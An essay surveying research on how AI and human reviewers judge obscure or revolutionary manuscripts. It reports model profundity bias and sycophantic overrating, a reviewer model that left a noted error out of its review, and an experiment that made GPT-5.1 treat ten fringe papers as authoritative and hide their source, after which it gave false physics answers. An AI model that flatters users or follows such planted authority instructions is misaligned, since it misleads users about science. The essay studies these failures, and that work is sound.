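In *The Guru Effect* (Sperber, 2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". In his account, people expect what they hear to be worth the effort of understanding it, so when a trusted author writes a difficult sentence, they expect the extra effort to bring extra insight. If they can't find a clear meaning, their trust leads them to almost rule out the possibility that the author had no good reason to be obscure, and they conclude that the thought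 was too deep for plain words.

*L'Effet-Gourou* (Sperber, 2009), a French version of the essay, compares these readers to a child whose teacher says that cucumbers are 95% water. The child can't see how a solid object could be mostly water, but believes the teacher and keeps thinking about it. This is a sensible way to learn, but it goes wrong when readers treat the supposed depth of a sentence as a new reason to trust its author, which makes the next obscure sentence seem even deeper.

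On this account, obscurity should not help an unknown author, because readers lower their expectations and give up. Pennycook's sentences had no named author and still got fairly high ratings, perhaps because the instructions asked people to think about what each one might mean. An assistant is in much the same position, because its user has asked it to engage with the text and it won't abandon a tedious manuscript after two pages, as a busy physicist would. If it tries hard enough to make sense of the text, it may add meaning that the text lacks.

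### How profound do models find nonsense?

Early chat models did worse than people at judging Pennycook's nonsense sentences. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, reported that GPT-4 rated them 3.70 on average, while people rated them 2.56. GPT-4 also rated the plain facts and the quotations higher than people did, by a similar margin, so its overrating was not specific to nonsense. Several smaller models did overrate the nonsense in particular. One, Tk-Instruct, underrated everything, including the quotations.

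Asking the models to think step by step made no significant difference. This may be weak evidence about reasoning, because the researchers had each model output only a single token, its rating. Including one or a few rated examples in the prompt worked much better for GPT-4, lowering its ratings of the nonsense to the human level without changing its ratings of the facts and quotations. The stricter review prompt, by contrast, had lowered nearly all scores. Herrera-Berg and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that the one trained further on human feedback rated every type of statement higher. A single pair of models can't establish the cause, but the result fits what Sharma and colleagues found about users approving of flattering replies.

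All of those models are now obsolete. A more recent experiment, in Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), measured credibility, which is related to depth but not the same. Guan gave six models two empty New-Age statements, attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. Guan then kept the sentence structure but replaced the New-Age words with terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", which left the statements just as empty. The table shows the physicist's credibility rating minus the spiritual leader's, each on a scale from 1 to 7, when the models answered as themselves.

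| Who rated the statements | New-Age wording | Physics wording |
|---|---|---|
| People in 24 countries | +0.64 | no data |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.02 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | −0.92 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.09 | +1.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −4.60 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.92 | −0.46 |

People found the physicist more credible than the spiritual leader, even for New-Age prose. All six models preferred the spiritual leader for New-Age prose, but four of them preferred the physicist when the statements used physics vocabulary. Most of the change came from lower ratings for the spiritual leader. The physicist's ratings rose by at most 0.89 points, so physics vocabulary did not make the nonsense much more believable. The models seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the words, which doesn't help determine whether the words mean anything. A physicist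 who submits empty prose in the language of physics would pass that test. The evidence is thin because there were only two statements of each kind, and four of the six models answered with little or no reasoning.

BullshitBench is a better test of whether models notice nonsense without prompting. It asks questions that make no sense and records whether the model says so, partly notices, or answers as if the question were valid. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, tested 88 model configurations and reports clear pushback in 2% to 91% of cases, depending on the configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, and Claude models took the top 11 places. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every model accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025.

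But Sonnet 4.6 also favoured confident wording most consistently in the matched rewrites, and praised something in the "jumble of balance" sentence. A sentence that a user offers as a contribution invites appreciation, so a model may be less likely to challenge it than a question with a senseless premise. A model that often pushes back on senseless questions might also reject unfamiliar ones that make sense.

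None of these experiments gave a model the same weak argument in both plain and abstract language. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' rewrites of conference papers, where elaborate vocabulary made almost no difference. Those papers had experiments for the reviewer to assess, so the result may not hold for purely conceptual manuscripts.

### Models as graders of philosophical arguments

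Even if abstract language has little effect on a model, the model still needs to judge the argument. Cooper and colleagues collected short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, and 951 critiques of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, overall and on features such as how strong and how central its objection was.

One position tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The moral claim enters through the second premise, which endorses all of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs by calling them true. One critique instead objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus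 4 gave it 0.9 and said that it had identified a well-known fallacy. Opus 4 apparently recognised the critique's resemblance to a standard objection without checking where the moral claim enters the argument, even though the argument is only three short sentences in plain English.

GPT-5, the best-performing model in the study, rated 209 critiques with an average error of 0.208 against the main expert's first ratings. The overall rating accounted for half of this measure. A second expert's error was 0.139, so models were approaching expert agreement in 2025 but had not reached it.

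The researchers also tested whether models could correctly rank critiques of the same position, which matters more to a reviewer than getting the average score right. They weighted each mistake by how far apart the expert had rated the two critiques. GPT-5's error was 0.080, a little under half the 0.173 that random ratings would produce. These figures may overstate how well the models judge arguments, because a model could do fairly well by recognising the style. Long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, and model-written ones tended to be weak.

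More capable models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly and Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over. If so, the mathematical results of 2026 are weak evidence that a model can assess a new concept of information. Models have improved since GPT-5, and Epoch AI now publishes newer models' scores on an enlarged dataset of 1,461 arguments.

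Four to six of the experts rated the same critiques separately, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason and not because others disagreed. Encouragingly, almost all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. An assistant can likewise assess the arguments in a manuscript about free will without first deciding whether people have it.

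Authors who redefine a concept may also ask a model to help with the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model find counterexamples to a definition and another repair it, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. A model acting as judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did. More rounds made the definitions longer but not more accurate. A definition that has gained several qualifying clauses with a chatbot's help may therefore be no better than the author's first attempt.

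### A grand sentence in plain words

Suppose a manuscript's abstract contains this sentence: "Reality is information disclosing itself to the observers it constitutes, and time is the irreversibility of that disclosure." An assistant can restate it as separate claims, using the definitions the author gives later.

| Plain claim | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| "Information" means any difference between possible states of a system. | Definition |
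| An "observer" is any system whose state comes to depend on the state of another. | Definition |
| Everything physical contains information. | Truism, given the first definition |
| Observers are part of the physical world. | Truism |
| Once an observer has recorded something, nothing can undo the record. | Could be false |
| Time passes only where observers make records. | Could be false, but only if the author says what we would then observe |

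The claim about records is false under the author's definition. A standard operation in quantum computing flips one bit if a second bit is 1. The first bit's state then depends on the second's, so by that definition the first bit is an observer with a record. Repeating the operation restores the first bit and removes the record.

The author might reply that an observer must be something large, such as a person or a measuring instrument. Under that definition, the claim is roughly right, but physicists already accept it as a consequence of the second law of thermodynamics, which makes some processes practically impossible to reverse. The sentence seems both new and true only if "observer" can have both meanings. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT mixed meanings in the same way.

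The remaining claim, about time, may be the author's real idea. Physicists could test it if the author predicts that a clock shielded from everything that could record its state would run differently from an identical clock in the open, and says by how much. If the author says that no observation could ever differ, the manuscript proposes a new way of describing time, which might be clearer or simpler than the usual one but would not overturn any physics.

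An assistant can be too charitable when it rewrites abstract sentences as plain claims. Cooper and colleagues found that raters easily read a good objection into a vague critique, and that models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident and then showed that they hadn't understood it. The manuscript's author should therefore confirm that each plain claim matches the original meaning. If the author rejects every version and can't supply another, the assistant has no claim to assess.

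### New concepts that were obscure at first

An author may object, with some reason, that real advances would have failed this exercise, because a new idea often comes before the words for it. Newton and Leibniz built calculus on infinitely small quantities, which they could not define consistently and which the philosopher George Berkeley mocked in 1734 as "the ghosts of departed quantities". Mathematicians replaced them with a precise account of limits only in the nineteenth century, but until then anyone could still use calculus to find an area or a tangent and check the answer another way. An assistant can accept unclear foundations if the author derives something from them that others can check.

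Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity changed a concept as basic as any in the invented sentence. Physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not, whoever observes them. Einstein asked how anyone could establish this for events in different places, and answered with a definition. Light leaves clock A when A reads *t*(A), reaches clock B when B reads *t*(B), and returns to A when A reads *t′*(A). The clocks are synchronised if the outward and return journeys take the same time:

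*t(B) − t(A) = t′(A) − t(B)*

By itself this only settles how to use a word. Einstein combined it with two claims that could have been false. One was that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion, and the other was that light travels at the same speed however its source moves. It follows that observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous. If one observer finds that two flashes a distance *L* apart are simultaneous, another who moves at speed *v* along the line between them finds a gap of

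*vL / (c² √(1 − v²/c²))*

For flashes 300,000 kilometres apart and an observer moving at 30 kilometres a second, the gap is about a ten-thousandth of a second, which is small enough to explain why the old concept had worked so well.

The same reasoning implies that moving clocks run slow by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). In an experiment published in 1977, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, kept unstable particles called muons circling at 99.94% of the speed of light. If time were the same for everyone, the muons would have lasted 2.2 microseconds on average, as they do at rest, but they lasted about 64 microseconds.

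Even without knowing about the muons, a reviewer in 1905 could have seen that the new definition and two stated assumptions led to a result that the old concept of time ruled out. The reviewer could also have followed the paper's opening, where Einstein explains simultaneity with a train that arrives as the hand of a watch points to 7. An author who thinks that time depends on observers' records could start the same way, by saying how far apart the two clocks should drift in a day.

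## Can AI reviewers find a fatal flaw?

A reviewer who ignores a manuscript's tone and its author's hopes still has to determine whether the argument fails. A manuscript that claims a paradigm shift can contain local errors, such as a wrong step in a derivation or an impossible value in a table. It can also fail globally, when the theory as a whole conflicts with well-established results even if every step follows from the one before. Researchers have mostly tested AI reviewers on local errors, because someone who plants a wrong sign in a paper knows exactly what the reviewer should find.

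### Errors that authors admitted

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on real errors. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors, all acknowledged by the authors and serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false alarms, although a few may have been real errors that nobody had noticed. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once, so a single report of no errors was weak evidence that a paper was sound.

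Newer models do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 of the SPOT errors, all faulty equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while the Paper Assistant Tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the harder ones, and has separate agents check each segment with access to the whole paper. For one paper on abstract spaces, Gemini's response to the single request accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

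Models have improved less since o3 than the jump from 21% to 90% suggests. Equations and proofs were already o3's best category, at 62.6% over four attempts. SPOT's original grader also required a model to locate the error correctly, whereas Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of it. The gap between 16 and 26 is more informative because the papers and grader were the same.

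They did not count false alarms in that test, but they did offer an earlier version of the tool to authors at STOC, a theory conference, and ICML, a machine-learning conference. Among those who answered a survey, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said the tool had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. Only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML called its feedback mostly or entirely factual. The tool still sometimes marks a correct proof as wrong.

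### Errors planted in real papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors affected citations, calculations, mathematics and general consistency, and ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation whose units cannot match. Each reviewer also received a clean copy of every paper. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each reviewer found, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with detailed instructions on what to check.

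| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

Instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Claude Code can run programs and fetch papers, but with the one-sentence request it only read each astrophysics paper and replied. With detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers and equations, but it still never retrieved a cited paper. The researchers' own system, SKEPTHICAL, is required to retrieve cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with at most 26.7% for any other reviewer. Overall, it found 70.6%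 of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning.

Excluding two small open models, at most 9% of the problems each reviewer reported in clean astrophysics papers were clearly wrong, and at most 23% in clean machine-learning papers. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These two figures are uncertain because SKEPTHICAL's mathematics checker decided which objections were false. Even so, an author whose theory depends on long derivations should ask exactly where the supposed mistake is.

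Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best reviewer was GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. It caught 71.6% of the planted errors:

- 85% of flaws in experimental design or analysis;
- 83% of false claims;
- 70% of faulty reasoning;
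- 47% of small changes to equations and numbers.

The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and found only 33 clearly valid, so even a perfect reviewer might not have scored 100%. They did not measure false positives in this test. When they put OpenAIReview online with a different model, users voted on only 2.5% of its comments. Users voted down 283 comments, and a language model classified 38.5% of those as false positives.

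AI reviewers find deleted material harder to notice than altered text. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors were too easy to catch until he began removing text as well as changing it. GPT-5.5 caught the most, with 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's preregistration details and its statement that every measure and exclusion had been reported. No system mentioned either. He did not check for false alarms, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors.

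The main fault of a manuscript that claims a paradigm shift can also be an omission. If its author never mentions the experiments that the old theory explained, a reviewer has no incorrect sentence to mark.

### When the conclusion no longer follows

A paper can also fail because its results don't support its conclusions. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers notice this flaw, using 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. A language model made 391 altered versions in which the argument no longer held. For example, it presented a correlation as a cause, or lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 without changing the conclusion. Another 540 versions had only harmless changes, such as British spelling or extra white space.

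Dycke and Gurevych then compared each review with the review of the original paper. A competent reviewer should make more comments about soundness, sound less positive and give a lower score after the harmful changes, but not after the harmless ones. They summarised the difference for each measure as

*z = |average change after harmful edits − average change after harmless edits| / standard deviation after harmless edits*

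and averaged the three values. An artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw scored 1.70, which confirms that the method can detect a good reviewer. The best of the 12 real ones scored 0.13, and none responded significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits. The harmless edits changed the reviews a good deal. Depending on the reviewer, only 27% to 57% of the points made in either review appeared in both.

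The models in that experiment, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. Some of the planted flaws were also mild, such as changing a claim to beat certain rivals into a claim to beat "all existing models". Many human reviewers might accept that too, but the experiment did not test any.

*ProReviewer* (2026) reports a more direct test on 115 of the altered papers. A system succeeded if its review listed the planted error as a weakness. The best system, a small model trained for reviewing, succeeded on 27% of the papers. A much larger general model inside a reviewing program called AI-Scientist-v2 succeeded on 21%. In some failures, the small model had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. Noticing a flaw and giving it proper weight are separate skills, and most of the 12 models that Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* overrated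 weak papers.

These rates are far below the 70% to 85% that Nguyen and colleagues report for similar kinds of error. GPT-5.5 is a stronger model, which probably explains much of the gap. OpenAIReview also searches every passage for mistakes, while a conference-style review usually has room for only a few main points. An author who wants to know whether an argument holds should therefore ask specifically for errors, since a general review may omit some.

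### Criticisms that human reviewers made

Planted errors may differ from the problems reviewers raise in practice. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) split human conference reviews from 2025 into separate points and checked which also appeared in AI reviews of the same papers. On average, five models covered 89% of the strengths people had noted but only 79% of the weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 missed 30% of the weaknesses and GPT-5 missed 7%. GPT-5 listed about ten weaknesses per paper, compared with 5.6 in a human review, so it had more chances to match one.

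A stricter comparison gives much lower figures. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They counted a match only if both reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of the paper, and limited each AI review to five points. One AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's points, about the same share as a second human did (26%). The small model that judged matches for Żurawicki and colleagues may have counted them too loosely.

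Kim and colleagues also had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging the individual criticisms. The scientists considered 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did, which fits the earlier concern that AI reviewers' verdicts are not independent.

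Missing criticisms of a paper as a whole could be a serious problem. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the whole paper, such as comments on its novelty or scope. An objection to a new theory's basic premise would probably be this kind of comment.

### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose an AI reviewer finds the fatal error in 80% of unsound manuscripts and wrongly reports a fatal error in 10% of sound ones. Based on the best results with planted errors, we might hope for roughly this accuracy. The reviewer in the earlier example of 10,000 revolutionary manuscripts had the same accuracy, and only 0.4% of the manuscripts it approved were sound.

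That may be too pessimistic, because many unsound manuscripts contain several fatal errors. If each had three, and the reviewer had an independent 80% chance of catching each one, only 0.8% of unsound manuscripts would pass. About 80 unsound manuscripts and 9 sound ones would then pass, so about 10% of those that passed would be sound. But if all three errors depend on the same mistaken premise, a reviewer who accepts it may miss all of them.

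### Ten fringe papers

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, and four colleagues tested how easily supplied papers can change what a model says about physics (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models eroding science understanding*). One subject was the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure it very precisely, but no accepted theory predicts it. The other was gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that LIGO first detected in 2015.

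For each subject, two physicists picked ten papers from viXra, an online archive for alternative theories. Their colleagues uploaded the papers to a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 and told it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. They did not retrain the model. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per subject, and writing the instructions took a few hours more.

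The physicists asked the ordinary and the customised ChatGPT eleven questions and marked each answer out of ten. The table shows both experts' marks for five of the questions.

| Question | Ordinary GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 with fringe papers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law of physics explain the fine-structure constant? | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Is there a closed mathematical expression for it? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
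| Can one derive it from the best way to pack objects together? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| What are gravitational waves? | 7 and 9 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Has LIGO detected gravitational waves? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |

The ordinary model never scored below 6. The experts knew which version had produced each answer, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The customised model's answers included the claim that LIGO's signals were not the waves predicted by general relativity. These answers were long, fluent and full of citations, and the three authors who were not physicists say they could not have told the difference without help.

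Some of the faults were visible without expert knowledge. The customised model described formulas for the fine-structure constant as "independent but mutually consistent". One of them, which treats electrons as knots in spacetime, gives 136.85 for the inverse of the constant. Another, based on the golden ratio, gives 137.035999, which matches the measured value to that many digits. The knot formula is therefore wrong by more than one part in a thousand, yet the model listed both as support for the same conclusion.

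Collins and colleagues also told several unmodified models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked for a paper suitable for *Physical Review Letters*. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models flagged this, and none flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a pair.

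The second problem takes one line to check. As two bodies spiral together, their gravitational waves rise in frequency. For a black hole that does not spin, the orbit becomes unstable at a frequency of about

*f = c³ / (6√6 π G M)*

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* the total mass. Two black holes of 30 solar masses each reach about 73 hertz, well within LIGO's range. The invented pair reaches about 4 hertz, and LIGO detects very little below 10.

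But Collins and colleagues asked the models to write up the discovery, so the models may have failed to check it because nobody asked them to. The PseudoBench researchers found that an agent rejected absurd claims far more often when they stopped telling it to support them. Collins and colleagues did not ask the models to review a finished paper about the black hole, which would have been a better test of an AI reviewer.

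### Knowing what not to read

Collins and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' lack of face-to-face contact with scientists. They argue that scientists learn through years of such contact which colleagues to trust, what to read and, above all, what not to read. A gravitational-wave physicist can therefore reject most fringe papers without working through them. A language model has only text, and they argue that training on such a wide range of it, including fringe science, may even be a handicap.

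The main experiment doesn't support this explanation very well. The ordinary GPT-5.1 had no contact with physicists, yet it gave the mainstream answer to every question. Its answer on the fine-structure constant described the resemblance to golden-ratio formulas as a coincidence, and the experts scored that answer 8 and 9. Collins and colleagues say this happens because mainstream science dominates the technical text on the internet. If so, a model can learn much of a community's judgement about what to ignore from the community's writing.

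The customised model failed because the instructions and the supplied papers overrode what it had learned in training. A physics graduate told to answer only from the same ten papers, and never to compare them with other work, would have written something similar. The researchers didn't test the instructions or the papers alone, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the failure.

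Their explanation is more convincing for topics with little literature. They asked several models whether current detectors could pick up a hypothetical symmetrical "breathing" gravitational wave. Most of the answers were bland, and some suggestions ignored the fact that a detector several kilometres long can't be turned. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a limited grasp of a subfield's methods was one of three weaknesses behind most of the incorrect AI criticisms. New theories often address questions with little literature, so a model's general knowledge of the consensus may not be enough to judge them.

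An assistant reviewing a manuscript has the disputed text in its context, as the customised model did. The effect should be weaker, because the assistant usually isn't told to treat the text as authoritative. But an author's argument that the old paradigm's standards no longer apply is much like the instruction not to compare, and a request to help develop the theory rather than judge it is even closer to that instruction.

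An assistant can detect the effect by asking the same model the manuscript's central question in a new conversation, without the manuscript. If the answer changes once the model has read the manuscript, the assistant should be able to point to the argument or measurement that changed it. The first answer doesn't settle whether the manuscript is right, because a model trained on the chemistry books of 1770 would have answered in favor of phlogiston. But if the assistant can find only the author's assertion, it has no reason to abandon the consensus.

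### Errors that the tests leave out

The benchmarks mostly cover errors that a reader can find within the paper. Son and colleagues removed any error that required outside data or other papers to detect. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors with a definite location, and Nguyen and colleagues counted a detection only if the reviewer quoted the altered passage. The planted citation errors come closest to testing whether reviewers notice conflicts with outside knowledge, and in astrophysics the reviewers found fewer of these than of any other kind. Detecting the impossible neutron star also required outside knowledge, but that error was confined to one value in one sentence.

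The golden-ratio formula shows what a global error looks like. With φ for the golden ratio, about 1.618, it reads:

*1/α = 360/φ² − 2/φ³ + 1/(3φ)⁵*

A reviewer who checks each step of the arithmetic will find no errors, and the result agrees with the measured value of 1/α to about nine digits. But the strength of electromagnetism depends on the energy of the measurement, and in high-energy particle collisions 1/α falls to about 128. A formula built only from fixed numbers gives the same value at every energy, so the paper would have to explain why geometry determines the low-energy value and what determines the values at other energies.

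## Do human and AI reviewers recognise radical work that is right?

A reviewer can understand a radical manuscript, find no error in it and still reject it, as an astronomer might have rejected Copernicus in 1550. To measure how often this happens, researchers would ideally give reviewers many radical manuscripts, some right and some wrong, without saying which were which. But science has had few revolutions, and most reviewers already know how those ended. Most studies therefore measure a substitute, either whether a paper combines earlier work in unusual ways or how often other researchers later cited it.

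### Human reviewers and novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) is one of the best-designed studies of human reviewers. It was run within a real grant competition, in which an American medical school was funding research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 researchers from the school evaluated 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, without knowing who had written them or who else was judging them.

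Evaluators were harshest on proposals close to their own expertise, which they scored about one point out of 10 lower than the most distant ones. Evaluators were assigned at random, so differences in proposal quality can't explain this gap. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems. If only the closest specialists had judged each proposal, its rank would have changed by an average of 32 places out of 150.

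The most novel fifth of the proposals also scored lower, by a comparable amount, although among the less novel ones a little extra novelty raised scores. This is weaker evidence of bias, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The researchers adjusted for the topic, the applicant's publication record and the proposal's format, using the 689 evaluations with enough information to do so. They could not rule out that very novel proposals really were less worth funding.

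Novel papers do slightly better than others in the long run. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined about a million articles from 2001. They called an article novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant areas. Over 14 years, the most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1% than comparable non-novel papers. If a non-novel paper has a 1% chance of being cited that often, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance.

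Recognition also came late, and often from outside the field. The highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. The highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average citations, was 18% lower. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that leading journals resist novel work, but their data included only published papers, so leading journals may have rejected the novel papers or never received them.

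Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied rejected manuscripts as well as accepted ones. Two publishers gave them records of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 journals in the physical sciences. The researchers measured a manuscript's novelty by its most unusual pairs of cited journals and its conventionality by its typical pair, so the same manuscript could score high on both.

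The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, a sizeable difference given an overall acceptance rate of 32%. But they also accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional, although *Cell* itself had the opposite preference. Overall, the journals seem to have preferred manuscripts that added a few unusual combinations to a familiar base. Editors accepted novel manuscripts more often even when reviewers' recommendations were equally favourable, so some of the preference for novelty came from the editors.

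Grant evaluators and journals may differ because a proposal is only a plan, while a manuscript usually contains results. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention a theory that sceptical evaluators will accept a novel idea if its author has persuasive results. If so, a manuscript that offers new foundations for physics but no new measurement would probably be judged more like a grant proposal. If its reference list were also ordinary, neither study would have counted it as novel.

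### Rejections that look foolish later

*Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality", according to Teplitskiy and colleagues. They ask whether such mistakes are systematic. A list of rejected papers whose findings later won Nobel prizes can't show this, because it leaves out the rejected papers that were wrong.

In the earlier example of 10,000 revolutionary manuscripts, the reviewer rejects 1 sound manuscript and 7,992 unsound ones. Someone who collected only the rejections later shown to be wrong would find just the 1 sound manuscript. The reviewer would look hostile to new ideas, despite having accepted 9 of the 10 sound manuscripts and been right in almost every rejection.

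Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) avoided this problem by following all 1,008 manuscripts in their sample, submitted to three leading medical journals about ten years earlier. The three journals published 62, and other journals eventually published 757. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, and their editors had turned down 12 of those without consulting reviewers.

The journals missed all of the top 14 papers partly because they accepted so few papers overall. A random draw of 62 of the 819 published papers would have included only about one of the top 14 on average, and none of them about a third of the time. So the journals did no better than chance at the very top, but the result is little evidence that they did worse. Some of the 14 may also have suited a specialist journal better. Below the very top, papers with more enthusiastic reviews generally received more citations.

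Other evidence suggests that rejections are usually somewhat informative. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that papers one journal had rejected later collected, on average, 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. But citations don't establish that a paper was right, let alone radical, because researchers often cite papers for their useful methods.

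### Novel, disruptive and correct

The disruption index comes closer to the idea of a paradigm shift, because it measures whether later researchers cite a paper in place of its predecessors or along with them. It sorts later papers into three groups:

*D = (F − B) / (F + B + K)*

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and K is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. The table shows four invented cases.

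| Cite only the paper (F) | Cite both (B) | Cite only its references (K) | Disruption index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | −0.40 |
| 60 | 20 | 920 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first and third papers have the same number of citations of each kind, but the third has an index close to zero because it builds on famous work that many people still cite without citing the third paper. The fourth has only four citations but the highest possible index, because nobody else cites the obscure work in its reference list. A high index can therefore mean that a paper replaced its predecessors or that hardly anyone was reading them.

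Disruption is also different from novelty. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundation for the modern computer, had seven references, all to standard work in mathematics and logic. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, use it as an example of a breakthrough that would score as conventional on a novelty measure. Turing worked on the same problems as the logicians he cited, and gave a better account of what a mechanical procedure is. A combined microwave and television would be novel without replacing either appliance. Across 41 million papers, Li, Lin and Wu found that novelty and disruption were negatively correlated. New methods were more often disruptive than new theories, which tended to be novel but to leave the dominant ideas in place.

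Neither measure tests whether a paper is correct. A mistaken theory can score high on disruption if papers refuting it cite it but not its sources. The muon experiment that confirmed relativity in 1977 was correct, but it gave researchers no reason to stop citing Einstein, which would tend to keep its disruption score low.

Human reviewers seem unable to predict which papers will be disruptive. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared the review scores of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 with the papers' later influence. The ordinary disruption index covered only 35% of the 36,113 papers, so Huang also used a newer measure based on each paper's position in the citation network. Review scores had almost no correlation with this measure (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted papers were no more disruptive than rejected ones. These results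 could partly reflect flaws in the measure, which placed one prize-winning paper on generative models in the bottom 27%.

### High scores for weak papers

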